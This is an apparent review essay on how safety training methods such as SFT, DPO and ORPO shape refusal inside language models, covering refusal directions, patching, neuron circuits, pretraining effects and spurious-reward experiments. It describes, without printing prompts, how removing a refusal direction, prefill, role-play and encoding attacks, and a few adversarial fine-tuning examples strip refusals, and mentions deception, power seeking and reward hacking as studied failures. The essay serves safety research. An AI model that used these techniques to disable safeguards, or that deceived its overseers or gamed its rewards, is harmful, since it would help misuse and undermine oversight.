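A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the token is represented by several thousand numbers, called its activations. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's activations separately.

To find a refusal direction, researchers run a set of harmful requests *H* and a set of harmless requests *S* through the model, average the activations *h* at a given layer for each set, and subtract:

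$$r=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}h(x)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}h(x)$$

Finding this direction only establishes a correlation, because harmful requests also differ from harmless ones in topic and vocabulary. Researchers test whether the direction causes refusals by removing it from the activations, or adding more of it, and checking whether the model's refusals change. They compare two models' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

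A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label, such as whether an answer is the one raters preferred, from a weighted sum of the activations at one layer. High accuracy shows that the information is present at that layer, but the model may not use it, so a probe gives only correlational evidence.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature matches one recognisable concept. A crosscoder builds one dictionary for two models at once, which lets researchers see which features training kept, weakened or rotated. Both tools only describe features, so to learn what a feature does, researchers have to change it and observe the effect.

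Activation patching tests causes directly. Researchers run the model on a harmful request, replace the activations at one place with those from a harmless request, and measure how far the model moves from refusing towards complying. If *L* is the model's score for starting with a refusal minus its score for starting with compliance, the effect of the patch is

$$\Delta=\frac{L_{\text{patched}}-L_{\text{harmful}}}{L_{\text{harmless}}-L_{\text{harmful}}}$$

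Suppose *L* is 4 on the harmful request and −2 on the harmless one, and the patch lowers it from 4 to 1. The effect is −3/−6, or 0.5, so the patch produces half of the difference between the two requests. A negative value means that the patch strengthened the refusal, so the component had been weakening it.

### The case for a shared mechanism

The most direct evidence for a shared mechanism, and some of the earliest, comes from *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024). Jain and colleagues compared supervised safety training, DPO and unlearning, which trains a model to make harmful answers less likely. All three methods made small changes to the MLP weights that separated the activations of unsafe inputs from those of safe ones. The researchers did much of the work on an artificial task and also ran checks on two Llama models.

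Later work also points to the MLPs. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without the safety training. In a Qwen-based pair, copying all the MLP weights restored refusal on 17 to 27 of 30 harmful prompts, depending on the benchmark, while copying all the attention weights restored it on 2 to 10. In a Llama pair, the figures were 4 to 21 and 0 to 5. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 restored more than any other block of four layers in all six searches. This is causal evidence about where refusal is stored, but Zong and colleagues didn't compare training methods. They also found that adding more blocks from the safety-trained model sometimes reduced refusal, so the effect of a single block doesn't measure its share of the total.

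*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) studied 13 open chat models. In each, removing one direction from the activations suppressed refusal, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. Some of the models were trained with preference optimisation and others only by fine-tuning on examples, which suggests that different kinds of training lead to a similar mechanism. But the models had different pretrained bases, so the study couldn't show that two methods produce the same direction when applied to the same base model. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) have since argued that refusal occupies a cone containing several independent directions. If they are right, two models could share an average direction and still differ in the rest of the cone.

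*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2025) found that safety-trained models share a weakness. Their safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. After that, the trained model's probabilities for the next word are close to the base model's, so an answer to a harmful request that doesn't open with a refusal is likely to stay harmful.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, offer a reason why every method would have this weakness. SFT, RLHF and DPO all change an answer's probability token by token. Bach and colleagues argue that the training signal is stronger for early tokens than for later ones, partly because early tokens affect everything that follows. In an 8B Llama model answering harmful prompts, the KL divergence between the safety-trained and base versions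 fell from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 later on. When Bach and colleagues penalised, at every position, the tokens that the base model preferred more strongly than the trained one, the success rate of prefill attacks, which target the opening of the answer, dropped from 47.5% to 0.2%.

That intervention is good causal evidence that leftover base-model preferences make these attacks possible, but much weaker evidence that the preferences remain because training signals faded, since the penalty would work whatever their origin. The analysis also doesn't compare SFT, RLHF and DPO. Part of it compares the base version of Llama 3.1 with the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, so some of the differences may come from the change of release.

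The training data offer a simpler explanation. Suppose safety training raises the chance of a refusal opening from 20% to 95%. Counting only refusal and compliance, this is a KL divergence of 1.34. After a refusal opening, the base model might continue refusing 97% of the time and the trained model 99%, a divergence of only 0.01. The later words therefore provide almost no training signal for any method. On this account, the methods share the weakness because they all train on plain refusals. Qi and colleagues' own remedy fits this explanation well, because it changes the data by adding examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal partway through. Both explanations attribute the weakness to a common factor, but they lead to different fixes.

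### Three base models and three kinds of training

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), a different group from the BSO developers, make the best case for distinct mechanisms in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: SFT, SFT on examples that reason in writing before answering, and ORPO. They then extracted refusal directions from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and used activation patching on the same pairs.

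In all three models, the SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning examples. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between SFT and ORPO was still 0.72 in the late layers. Adding written reasoning therefore changed the direction more than adding a contrast with rejected answers did.

The patching results vary more from model to model. The table shows which components had the largest effects on refusal. Positive numbers mean that a component promoted refusal, and negative numbers mean that it suppressed refusal.

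| Base model | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | One attention head (−0.33) | One late MLP (+0.90) | Spread across MLPs |
| Gemma | Evenly spread (+0.24 to +0.47) | Two late MLPs (−0.44 and +0.25) | Evenly spread (+0.24 to +0.47) |
| Qwen | Late MLPs, promoting refusal | One late MLP (−0.36) | Late MLPs (up to +0.48) |

These effects are strongest in late layers, whereas Zong and colleagues found the most important weights in layers 8 to 11. Both results can be right, because copying weights shows where training stored the change, while patching shows where the model's state already determines the answer, which would normally be in a later layer.

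ORPO's loss contains the SFT loss, which makes the similarity between the two methods less surprising. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test DPO or RLHF, so we can infer little about those methods from this result. However, the similarity is more impressive because SFT and ORPO used different data. SFT used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO needed pairs of answers and used a separate set of 11,179 prompts built from the same safety dataset. This difference in data may also explain ORPO's lower attack success rates.

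The gap between reasoning and the other methods may not be due only to the practice of reasoning. GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote the reasoning used in training, so the gap may come partly from learning from a stronger model's text. It may also come partly from measuring refusal at the end of the prompt. After training on reasoning, Gemma and Qwen wrote out their thoughts before answering harmful and harmless requests alike. At the end of the prompt they were about to start reasoning whether or not they would refuse, so their activations there may not yet reflect the decision. Llama's results weaken the measurement explanation. After training on reasoning, Llama often refused direct harmful requests without writing any reasoning first, and its refusal direction still differed from those of the other two versions.

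Some of the component rankings are also unstable. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled their prompts, the new rankings for Gemma's reasoning version had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the original, but the correlations for its SFT and ORPO versions were only 0.45 and 0.39. Evenly spread effects would produce this instability, since components with nearly equal effects easily swap places, but it makes any detailed comparison of the SFT and ORPO circuits unreliable.

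The three kinds of training also left different weaknesses. Nguyen and colleagues tested direct requests and several classes of attack, with 60 prompts each. Role-play attacks succeeded 65% of the time against the SFT version of Llama. Attacks that put a harmful request in a misleading frame, including role play, succeeded roughly 10% to 17% of the time against the reasoning version and almost never against the ORPO version. Qwen's main weakness was encoding attacks, which disguise how a request is written. These succeeded more than 70% of the time against its base version, and one kind still worked on 18.3% of prompts after ORPO. With 60 prompts, the 95% interval for that 18.3% runs from about 11% to 30%, so small differences between classes mean little, but the gap between 65% and 17% is too large to be chance.

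Nguyen and colleagues suggest that SFT is vulnerable to misleading frames because it relies on attention heads, which are sensitive to wording. This could be true of Llama, but Gemma is a counterexample. Its SFT and ORPO versions both had evenly spread circuits, yet misleading frames succeeded about 50% to 60% of the time against the SFT version and never against the ORPO version. The broad shape of the circuit therefore doesn't explain why ORPO was safer on Gemma.

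When researchers steered the models by adding the refusal direction during answering, the results depended more on the base model than on the training. Strong steering cut Llama's accuracy on a general knowledge test to between 0% and 4% in all three versions. Gemma's accuracy hardly changed in any version. Qwen fell in between, and its SFT version either kept its accuracy or lost about half of it, depending on which layers the researchers steered.

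### Six methods with similar benchmark scores

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) covered more methods in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*. They trained three small models with PPO, DPO, SimPO, ORPO, GRPO and KTO, then trained probes to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. The table shows the probe's accuracy at its best layer and the model's score on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation and problem solving marked out of 10.

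| Added training | Llama 3B: MT-Bench | Probe | Qwen 4B: MT-Bench | Probe | SmolLM 3B: MT-Bench | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.33 | 84.4% | 7.35 | 89.0% | 4.84 | 76.6% |
| PPO | 6.23 | 84.7% | 7.37 | 89.0% | 4.94 | 76.6% |
| SimPO | 6.62 | 84.6% | 7.33 | 89.1% | 4.59 | 76.6% |
| DPO | 6.45 | 80.3% | 7.39 | 84.7% | 4.70 | 76.7% |
| GRPO | 6.36 | 94.6% | 7.35 | 94.8% | 4.69 | 81.8% |
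| KTO | 6.31 | 95.8% | 7.28 | 97.0% | 4.70 | 92.2% |
| ORPO | 2.12 | 78.6% | 5.41 | 85.4% | 4.70 | 76.9% |

DPO and KTO have nearly the same MT-Bench score on Llama, but their probe accuracies differ by 15.5 points. Crosscoder results suggest that KTO largely kept the original features and added some useful ones, while DPO rotated shared features and ORPO weakened them. Sinha and colleagues conclude that methods with similar behaviour can reorganise a model in quite different ways.

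The experiment is only indirectly relevant to safety gains. All three models were already instruction-tuned, the new training used general preference data, and no test measured safety. Apart from ORPO's losses, the MT-Bench scores changed little, so there was hardly any shared gain to explain. PPO and SimPO also barely changed the probe accuracies. Sinha and colleagues describe this as preserving the model's geometry, but the training may simply have been too light to change much. ORPO's collapse on Llama might have come from training that was too heavy, since its learning rate was ten times DPO's.

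The probes also used different data for different methods. KTO had its own version of the preference dataset, whose answers may have been easier to classify. A difference in data is less likely to explain GRPO's result, because PPO used the same version as GRPO and its probe stayed at the baseline.

I would put less weight on the crosscoder results.

For Llama, the KTO and ORPO crosscoders come from layers 23 to 26 and the others from layers 10 to 14, so comparing the methods partly means comparing different depths of the network. About 95% of the features in each dictionary had stopped activating by the end of training, so the comparison relies on the remaining 5% or so. Sinha and colleagues call their analysis diagnostic rather than causal.

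### SFT and DPO in the same neurons

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares SFT and DPO more directly, using training sets built from the same 4,000 jailbreak samples. On Qwen2.5-7B, SFT cut the success rate of unfamiliar jailbreaks from 40.1% to almost zero, while DPO cut it to 16.0%. DPO also changed the weights and activations less.

This looks like a difference of degree, with DPO changing the model in a similar way but by less. A lower learning rate or fewer updates could have the same effect. But the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect on safety, because its direction matters too. Mou and colleagues also trained with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a correction to add to them. In most layers LoRA produced larger changes than ordinary training, yet SFT with LoRA left the jailbreak success rate at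 7.8%.

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, asked whether SFT and DPO can both work through the same neurons. They began with models that had no safety training and searched for a refusal circuit, a small set of MLP neurons that can produce refusals by itself. The search gives each neuron an on-off switch and adjusts the switches towards three goals:

- The selected neurons alone should refuse harmful requests.
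- The rest of the model should comply with them.
- The selection should be as small as possible.

The resulting circuits contained less than 1% of the neurons. Switching them off raised attack success rates on HarmBench from 33–48% to 88–91%, far more than switching off the same number of random neurons. This is causal evidence, but the comparison somewhat overstates the circuits' importance because the search selected circuits whose removal would make the model comply.

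Yu and colleagues then ran SFT and DPO but let training change only the circuit. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench. In the unrestricted runs, training could change all the model's layers through LoRA.

| Model and method | Before | Unrestricted | Circuit only | Random neurons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SFT | 50.3% | 17.0% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 50.3% | 17.0% | 0.6% | 6.9% |
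| Qwen-2.5-7B, SFT | 34.0% | 0.6% | 6.9% | 20.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, DPO | 34.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B, SFT | 39.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 9.4% |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 39.6% | 16.4% | 7.6% | 37.7% |

SFT and DPO both achieved most of their possible gain through the same small set of neurons, so neither needs its own part of the network. But the experiment restricted which neurons they could change, and they may use others when unrestricted. Random neurons were sometimes enough too. With DPO, they worked as well as that set on Qwen and beat unrestricted training on Llama. The SFT and DPO results come from different datasets, so they don't show which method is better.

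*SafeEvo* also found that the overlap between circuits depends on where the search for them starts, which affects every comparison of circuits. When Yu and colleagues searched the same checkpoint several times from scratch, the circuits they found shared only 26% of their components on average, even though each could produce refusals. When they started each search from the previous checkpoint's circuit, neighbouring circuits overlapped by 78% to 98%. An overlap of 30% between an SFT circuit and a DPO circuit would therefore not show that the methods rely on distinct mechanisms, because two searches of a single model would differ just as much. Starting one search from the other's result could make the same two models look nearly identical.

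### From internal changes to causes

Patching and ablation test how a model's components affect its behaviour, but they don't show which ingredient of the training changed those components. SFT and DPO could strengthen the same MLPs through different ingredients, much as behavioural activation and the full therapy both changed negative thinking in the depression trial by Jacobson and colleagues.

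A shared refusal direction is particularly weak evidence of a shared cause. Any method that makes a model refuse must raise the probability of words that express a refusal. If the decision to refuse affects the output through this direction, removing the direction will undo the gain from every method, even if the gains have different causes.

Internal differences between methods are just as hard to interpret without a baseline, because two SFT runs with different random seeds may also end up with different directions and circuits. To attribute a difference to the method, researchers would have to show that SFT and DPO models differ more from each other than repeated SFT runs do. They would also have to show that the difference affects safety, which they can't do with a probe.

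A better test would remove one method's mechanism from a model trained with another. Suppose *m* is the attack success rate, and researchers take the refusal direction from an SFT model and remove it from a DPO model. The share of DPO's gain that disappears is

$$\frac{m(\text{DPO, direction removed})-m(\text{DPO})}{m(\text{base})-m(\text{DPO})}$$

If the base model has a rate of 50%, the DPO model 10%, and the DPO model with the other model's direction removed 42%, then removing that direction eliminates 32 points of the 40-point gain, or 80%. If removing the DPO model's own direction has a similar effect, and removing a random direction has almost none, the two methods' gains depend on much the same mechanism.

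Even this result wouldn't identify the cause, because that requires changing the training itself. Nguyen and colleagues came closest, because they varied two ingredients across three versions and also measured the circuits. Comparing SFT with ORPO tests the effect of contrast with rejected answers, and comparing the two kinds of SFT tests the effect of written reasoning. They left out a fourth version with both ingredients, partly because it would need written reasoning for unsafe answers, which well-aligned models often refuse to produce. Without that version, nobody can check whether the two ingredients change separate parts of the model or interfere with each other.

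## How much of the gain was already available in the base model?

Every method compared so far starts from a pretrained base model. If that model can already recognise a harmful request and write a refusal, fine-tuning may only have to make the refusal more likely. The base model would then be the largest factor the methods share.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a LLaMA model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples. They suggested that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style and format to use with people. This idea is now called the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to *OpenScholar* (2024), human raters found the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples concerned safety, and the model answered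 safely on 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, sort the later support for the hypothesis into three kinds: evidence that developers can adapt a model with few examples, by changing few parameters, or with a good prompt and no training. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such results show only that shallow methods work to some degree, not that alignment is entirely shallow. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that scores on objective tests keep rising with the number of fine-tuning examples, and they call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

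Part of this dispute comes from vague words such as "knowledge". Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace them with a length. For a task *T*, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{length of }P:\ \text{score of }P\text{ using }\theta\ \geq\ \delta\}$$

This is the size of the shortest program that reaches the target score when it can use the model. The program may contain a prompt, a training set or a file of weight changes. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. Programs of 151 kilobytes gave strong results on some tasks, but getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained often took megabytes or gigabytes. Post-training cut this by several orders of magnitude. An ability can therefore be present in the base model and still need a long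 program to reach it. The experiments covered mathematics, translation and instruction following, so they don't show how long the shortest program for safe behaviour would be.

The superficial safety alignment hypothesis applies this idea to safety. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises it as claiming that safety gains come from small reorientations of the directions along which a model decides. The refusal direction and the small circuits in *SafeEvo* fit this claim. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) judges such evidence compatible with the hypothesis in selected models, but not enough to show that post-training changes only style. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025), an opinion piece without experiments, concludes that developers should build values into the pretraining text from the start.

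### Refusals before any safety training

*Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and their chat versions on 100 harmful requests, counting answers that opened with a stock refusal phrase as refusals. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and the chat models refused 90%. Both refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't refusing at random.

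Base models also seem to refuse through some of the same mechanisms as chat models. Adding a refusal direction to the activations raised the base models' refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%, and removing it from Qwen and Gemma nearly eliminated their refusals. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* likewise found that the chat models' direction separates harmful from harmless prompts in four base models, although it states that base models do not refuse. The prompts may explain this disagreement, because the LessWrong post formatted each request as a conversation with an assistant, and text about assistants often contains refusals.

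Some of these refusals may come from other companies' safety training. Developers trained Qwen and Gemma after ChatGPT's refusals had spread across the web. Commenters also pointed out that Gemma 2's developers filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data, and that Qwen2's developers added synthetic text and instruction data. LLaMA 1's training data predate ChatGPT, yet it also refused about half the requests. It often did so bluntly or by claiming not to understand, and removing the refusal direction did not stop it from refusing. Pythia 12B, whose training data are public, refused 13%.

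A high refusal rate can also reflect incompetence. In the Hausa experiment in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, the untuned model refused every harmful prompt, but a judge rated 96.2% of those refusals as low quality. The model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts. It mostly couldn't write usable Hausa, whether the prompt was harmful or harmless.

The safety gain is the 42 points that fine-tuning adds to the base models' 48% refusal rate, so the base models contribute to it only by making those points easier to obtain. Researchers can test this by measuring how many of the 42 points they can get without training.

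### Prompts instead of training

Pythia's refusal rate rose from 13% to 100% when its prompt began with two sentences that described a chat with a helpful, polite assistant and didn't mention harm or refusal. Many of the responses were still incompetent refusals, so the rate overstates how well the prompt worked.

Small changes to the opening of a base model's answer can have a large effect on how often it is harmful. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes tests in which researchers fixed how a base Olmo model's answers began. When the answer began with "Okay", 42.4% of responses to unsafe requests were harmful, compared with 0.2% when a blank line came before the "Okay". Starting with "I sorry" made the model refuse unsafe requests, but also harmless ones such as how to stop a Python process.

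These results are good evidence that base models can already produce refusals, but weaker evidence that a prompt can replace safety training. The prompts that raise refusal most tend to raise it for harmless requests too, and adding the refusal direction likewise made the base models refuse harmless instructions. The behaviour is also not very stable, since a blank line can change the harmful-response rate by 42 points.

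### Small safety datasets

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi and colleagues (2023) mixed safety demonstrations into the general instructions they used to fine-tune LLaMA models. A few hundred demonstrations, about 3% of the mixture, made the models much safer with little loss of helpfulness. Adding many more made the models refuse safe requests that resembled dangerous ones.

A few hundred refusals can't teach a model which chemicals are poisonous or how fraud works, so the model must already know such things and must be learning from the examples what to do with that knowledge. But a small dataset doesn't work on every model. The roughly 1,000 STAR-1 examples that made a DeepSeek model much safer did almost nothing for Granite.

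Small datasets can also remove safety. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites work in which as few as ten adversarial examples jailbroke a safety-trained model. This supports the idea that fine-tuning selects among behaviours a model already has. It also means the base model can produce the harmful answer about as readily as the refusal, so its abilities can't explain why safety training leads to the refusal.

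### Changing the pretraining data and keeping the fine-tuning fixed

The best causal evidence comes from experiments that alter the base model and then apply identical fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. It used ordinary data for one and filtered out most text about AI for another. For the other two, it added synthetic stories and articles, about 1% of the data, in which AI systems behave either well or badly. It then tested whether each model chose an aligned or a misaligned action in scenarios about deception, power seeking and similar conduct.

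Before fine-tuning, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, the filtered model 31%, the model with bad examples 51% and the model with good examples 9%. After all four went through the same SFT and DPO, and with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with good examples 9%. The researchers had written the synthetic documents around these questions, but before fine-tuning the effect was about as large on questions without matching documents, where the rate was 40% for the ordinary model and 6% for the model with good examples.

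Two details limit what we can conclude from this about refusals. First, the safety examples in the shared fine-tuning mostly concerned harmful requests from users, so they did little to correct an AI's choices about its own conduct. Second, the model with bad examples was the worst of the four before fine-tuning but ended up better than the ordinary one, so a base model's behaviour is a poor guide to how it will respond to training.

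*Similar Models Learn Differently* measures refusals directly. The researchers made copies of one early checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B and trained each on a single kind of text for 500 million more tokens, about 1% of what the checkpoint had already seen. After identical SFT, the copies refused at nearly the same rate. All of them then went through DPO on general preference data, which reduces refusals. The table shows how many percentage points each copy's refusal rate fell on two tests that barely overlap with the safety text.

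| Last text in pretraining | Lost on AdvBench | Lost on unsafe XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 11.7 | 51.9 |
| Safety text | 8.4 | 35.7 |
| Filtered web text, then safety text | 2.6 | 34.8 |
| Safety text, then filtered web text | 12.7 | 50.7 |

The bottom two copies were trained on the same material in opposite order, so the protection depends on the safety text coming last. The protection wasn't specific to DPO. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task lowered refusal by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 points in the safety copy, although both learned the arithmetic equally well.

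The effect is less useful than it looks, because the safety copy also refused more harmless prompts, and a classifier for harmful content showed at most a weak difference between the copies. When the researchers added the same 500 million tokens to a checkpoint already trained on 4 trillion, the protection shrank from 9.1 points to about 0.5. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens, so a small batch of safety text at the end would probably do little to protect them.

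Removing harmful text from pretraining can make a model less safe. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They trained some only on safe text. They trained others also on harmful text that they had rewritten to explain the danger, or had turned into dialogues in which an assistant refuses. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes making such dialogues from the most harmful web pages. The models trained only on safe text were the least safe before fine-tuning. With ordinary sampling, models were safest when the researchers introduced the rewritten text partway through pretraining, both before and after all the models received the same instruction and safety training. A model probably has to read about harm to recognise it. But this experiment also moves refusal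 training into pretraining, so the base model's measured safety includes the effect of something that developers usually add later.

These experiments change the base model on purpose, while *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* measures the variation that arises anyway. The study applied the same SFT and DPO twice to each of 75 base models, which came from 25 pretraining datasets with three random seeds each. It attributes 49% of the variance in how often jailbreaks succeeded to the pretraining dataset, 32% to the particular pretraining run and 19% to the fine-tuning seed. The intervals around these estimates are wide, and the one for the dataset's share runs from 12% to 70%.

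The pretraining run mattered even more for which jailbreaks worked. Two fine-tuned copies of the same base model had failure rates that correlated at 0.984 across prompts. The correlation was 0.811 for copies of two base models that shared only their pretraining dataset, and 0.779 when the datasets also differed. Replacing the safety examples in SFT with other public ones left the gap between the first two correlations almost unchanged. The pretraining run is a plausible source of shared weaknesses, since any two methods that start from the same checkpoint inherit it. But these figures can't be compared with the effect of the fine-tuning method, because every model in this experiment was fine-tuned with the same one. Including PPO or ORPO versions would have added variance from the method and reduced the base model's share.

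### Random rewards in mathematics

The closest experiment to a placebo trial in this field is in mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, replacing the reward for correct answers with progressively worse substitutes. The model scored 49.4% before this training on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, and the table shows the gains from there.

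| Reward given for | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly gained little or got worse with random rewards.

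Shao and colleagues think training amplified a habit from pretraining. The Qwen model already wrote Python-like code, which it couldn't run, in 65% of its answers. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. After training on spurious rewards, the share of answers with code rose above 90%. More frequent use of code can't be the whole explanation, because if the two accuracies had stayed fixed, using code every time would have raised the score by only 11.5 points, to 60.9%.

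They also suggest how random rewards could strengthen a model's existing behaviour. GRPO limits the relative increase in a token's probability in one update. With a limit of 20%, a token at 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, and the limit could turn this into a drift towards whatever the model already does.

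Others have disputed nearly every part of this account. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The test problems were evidently in Qwen's training data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that most of seven popular papers on such training, including this one, had understated the models' starting scores. Wu and colleagues also found that the chat template lowered the untrained model's score, and that much of the gain came from adapting to the template.

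Memorised answers and bad baselines don't explain all of the gains. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reported gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too, and calculated that the drift caused by the limit on updates is too small to matter. They argue that a strong model gives few wrong answers, so random rewards rarely reinforce one. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two OLMo 2 checkpoints on identical answers to newly generated problems, with identical random rewards. With one set of answers, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. With another set, they gained 2.9 and 13.7. Since the training signal was the same, the difference must come from the checkpoints. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, treats the cause as unsettled because the studies used different prompts,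 models and limits on updates.

None of this is evidence about safety. Strengthening a model's habits helps when the model is already good at mathematics, but a model asked for a scam message may have a habit of complying, and random rewards could strengthen that habit just as well. The experiment does show that a higher score after training is not enough to credit the ingredient that was supposed to raise it, because the score can rise without that ingredient. Something similar may have happened when Apertus gained 19.5 points on ToxiGen from reinforcement learning without safety data. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends running spurious rewards as a routine control. For safety, the equivalent would be sham training on the same harmful prompts with shuffled labels.

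### General capability and safety scores

The base model could also raise safety scores simply by being more capable. Ren and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting capability progress as safety progress. They measured the capability of dozens of models by the first principal component of the models' results on standard benchmarks, then correlated this score with results on each safety benchmark. Many correlations were high, including those for moral knowledge and truthfulness, but resistance to jailbreaks did not rise with capability in the same way.

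Capability explains scores on some safety benchmarks much better than on others, and it explains the least about attack success rates, which most comparisons of fine-tuning methods use. Even a high correlation between capability and safety scores across released models is hard to interpret, because the companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training.

The pretraining experiments provide a newer and cleaner check, because they change safety while barely changing capability. The copies of OLMo in *Similar Models Learn Differently* stayed within about one point of each other on capability tests after SFT. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the added documents lowered average capability by at most 4 points, while misaligned choices after fine-tuning differed by 25 points. Sam and colleagues' models averaged between 35.6% and 37.2% on general benchmarks. In these cases, the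 base model's contribution to safety must be something more specific than general capability.

### What the base model can't explain

Janiak and colleagues found a spread of nearly 50 points on unfamiliar prompts among methods that started from the same checkpoint, though unequal tuning may account for part of it. If the base model supplied the whole gain, these methods should have done equally well. Some may be better than others at bringing out an ability the base model already has, but that difference would be a specific factor, and the base model would explain only why any of the methods work at all.

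Latent ability also doesn't explain the direction of the change. In the earlier example of the message to a grandmother, the RLHF optimum at β = 1 refuses 72% of the time. If we swap the reward for the scam with the reward for the refusal that offers help, the same calculation gives a model that refuses 17% of the time. The two cases have the same base model, algorithm and penalty, and differ only in their labels.

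Different methods usually share those labels too. Someone who accepts this argument could still believe that shared factors produce most of the gain, but would have to count the safety examples among those factors as well as the base model.

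## Which training ingredients change the result when they are added or removed?

Most studies that add or remove training ingredients test only one or two, chosen by the researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner let AI agents choose the ingredients, and the agents proposed 1,601 training methods. The researchers then repeated one of the agents' searches with some of the ingredients forbidden.

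### A search over 1,601 training methods

The study came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme (this Chen is neither of the two cited earlier). It covered ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user instead of holding to the truth). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent proposed a method, described it in writing before seeing any results, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. The agents saw each other's scores on a leaderboard, and each search lasted up to 48 hours. A monitor rejected methods that used benchmark data or answers from a stronger model, so no agent could succeed by making the small model imitate Claude.

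Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The score on a benchmark *b* is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed:

$$\text{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}$$

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.7 has closed 25% of its gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower when progress is uneven. If a method closes 64%, 27% and 1% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 31% but the geometric mean is 12%. A method that leaves one benchmark unimproved scores zero overall.

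The agents also had to preserve the model's general ability. The evaluator tested each trained model on 300 questions of general knowledge (MMLU), 200 school maths problems (GSM8K) and 200 instructions with checkable requirements (IFEval). It rejected a method if the 95% interval on any of these tests fell entirely below the untrained model's interval. With so few questions, a model could lose about 11 points and still pass. IFEval scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability stayed the same.

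The share of the gap that the winning methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. All ten top-scoring methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

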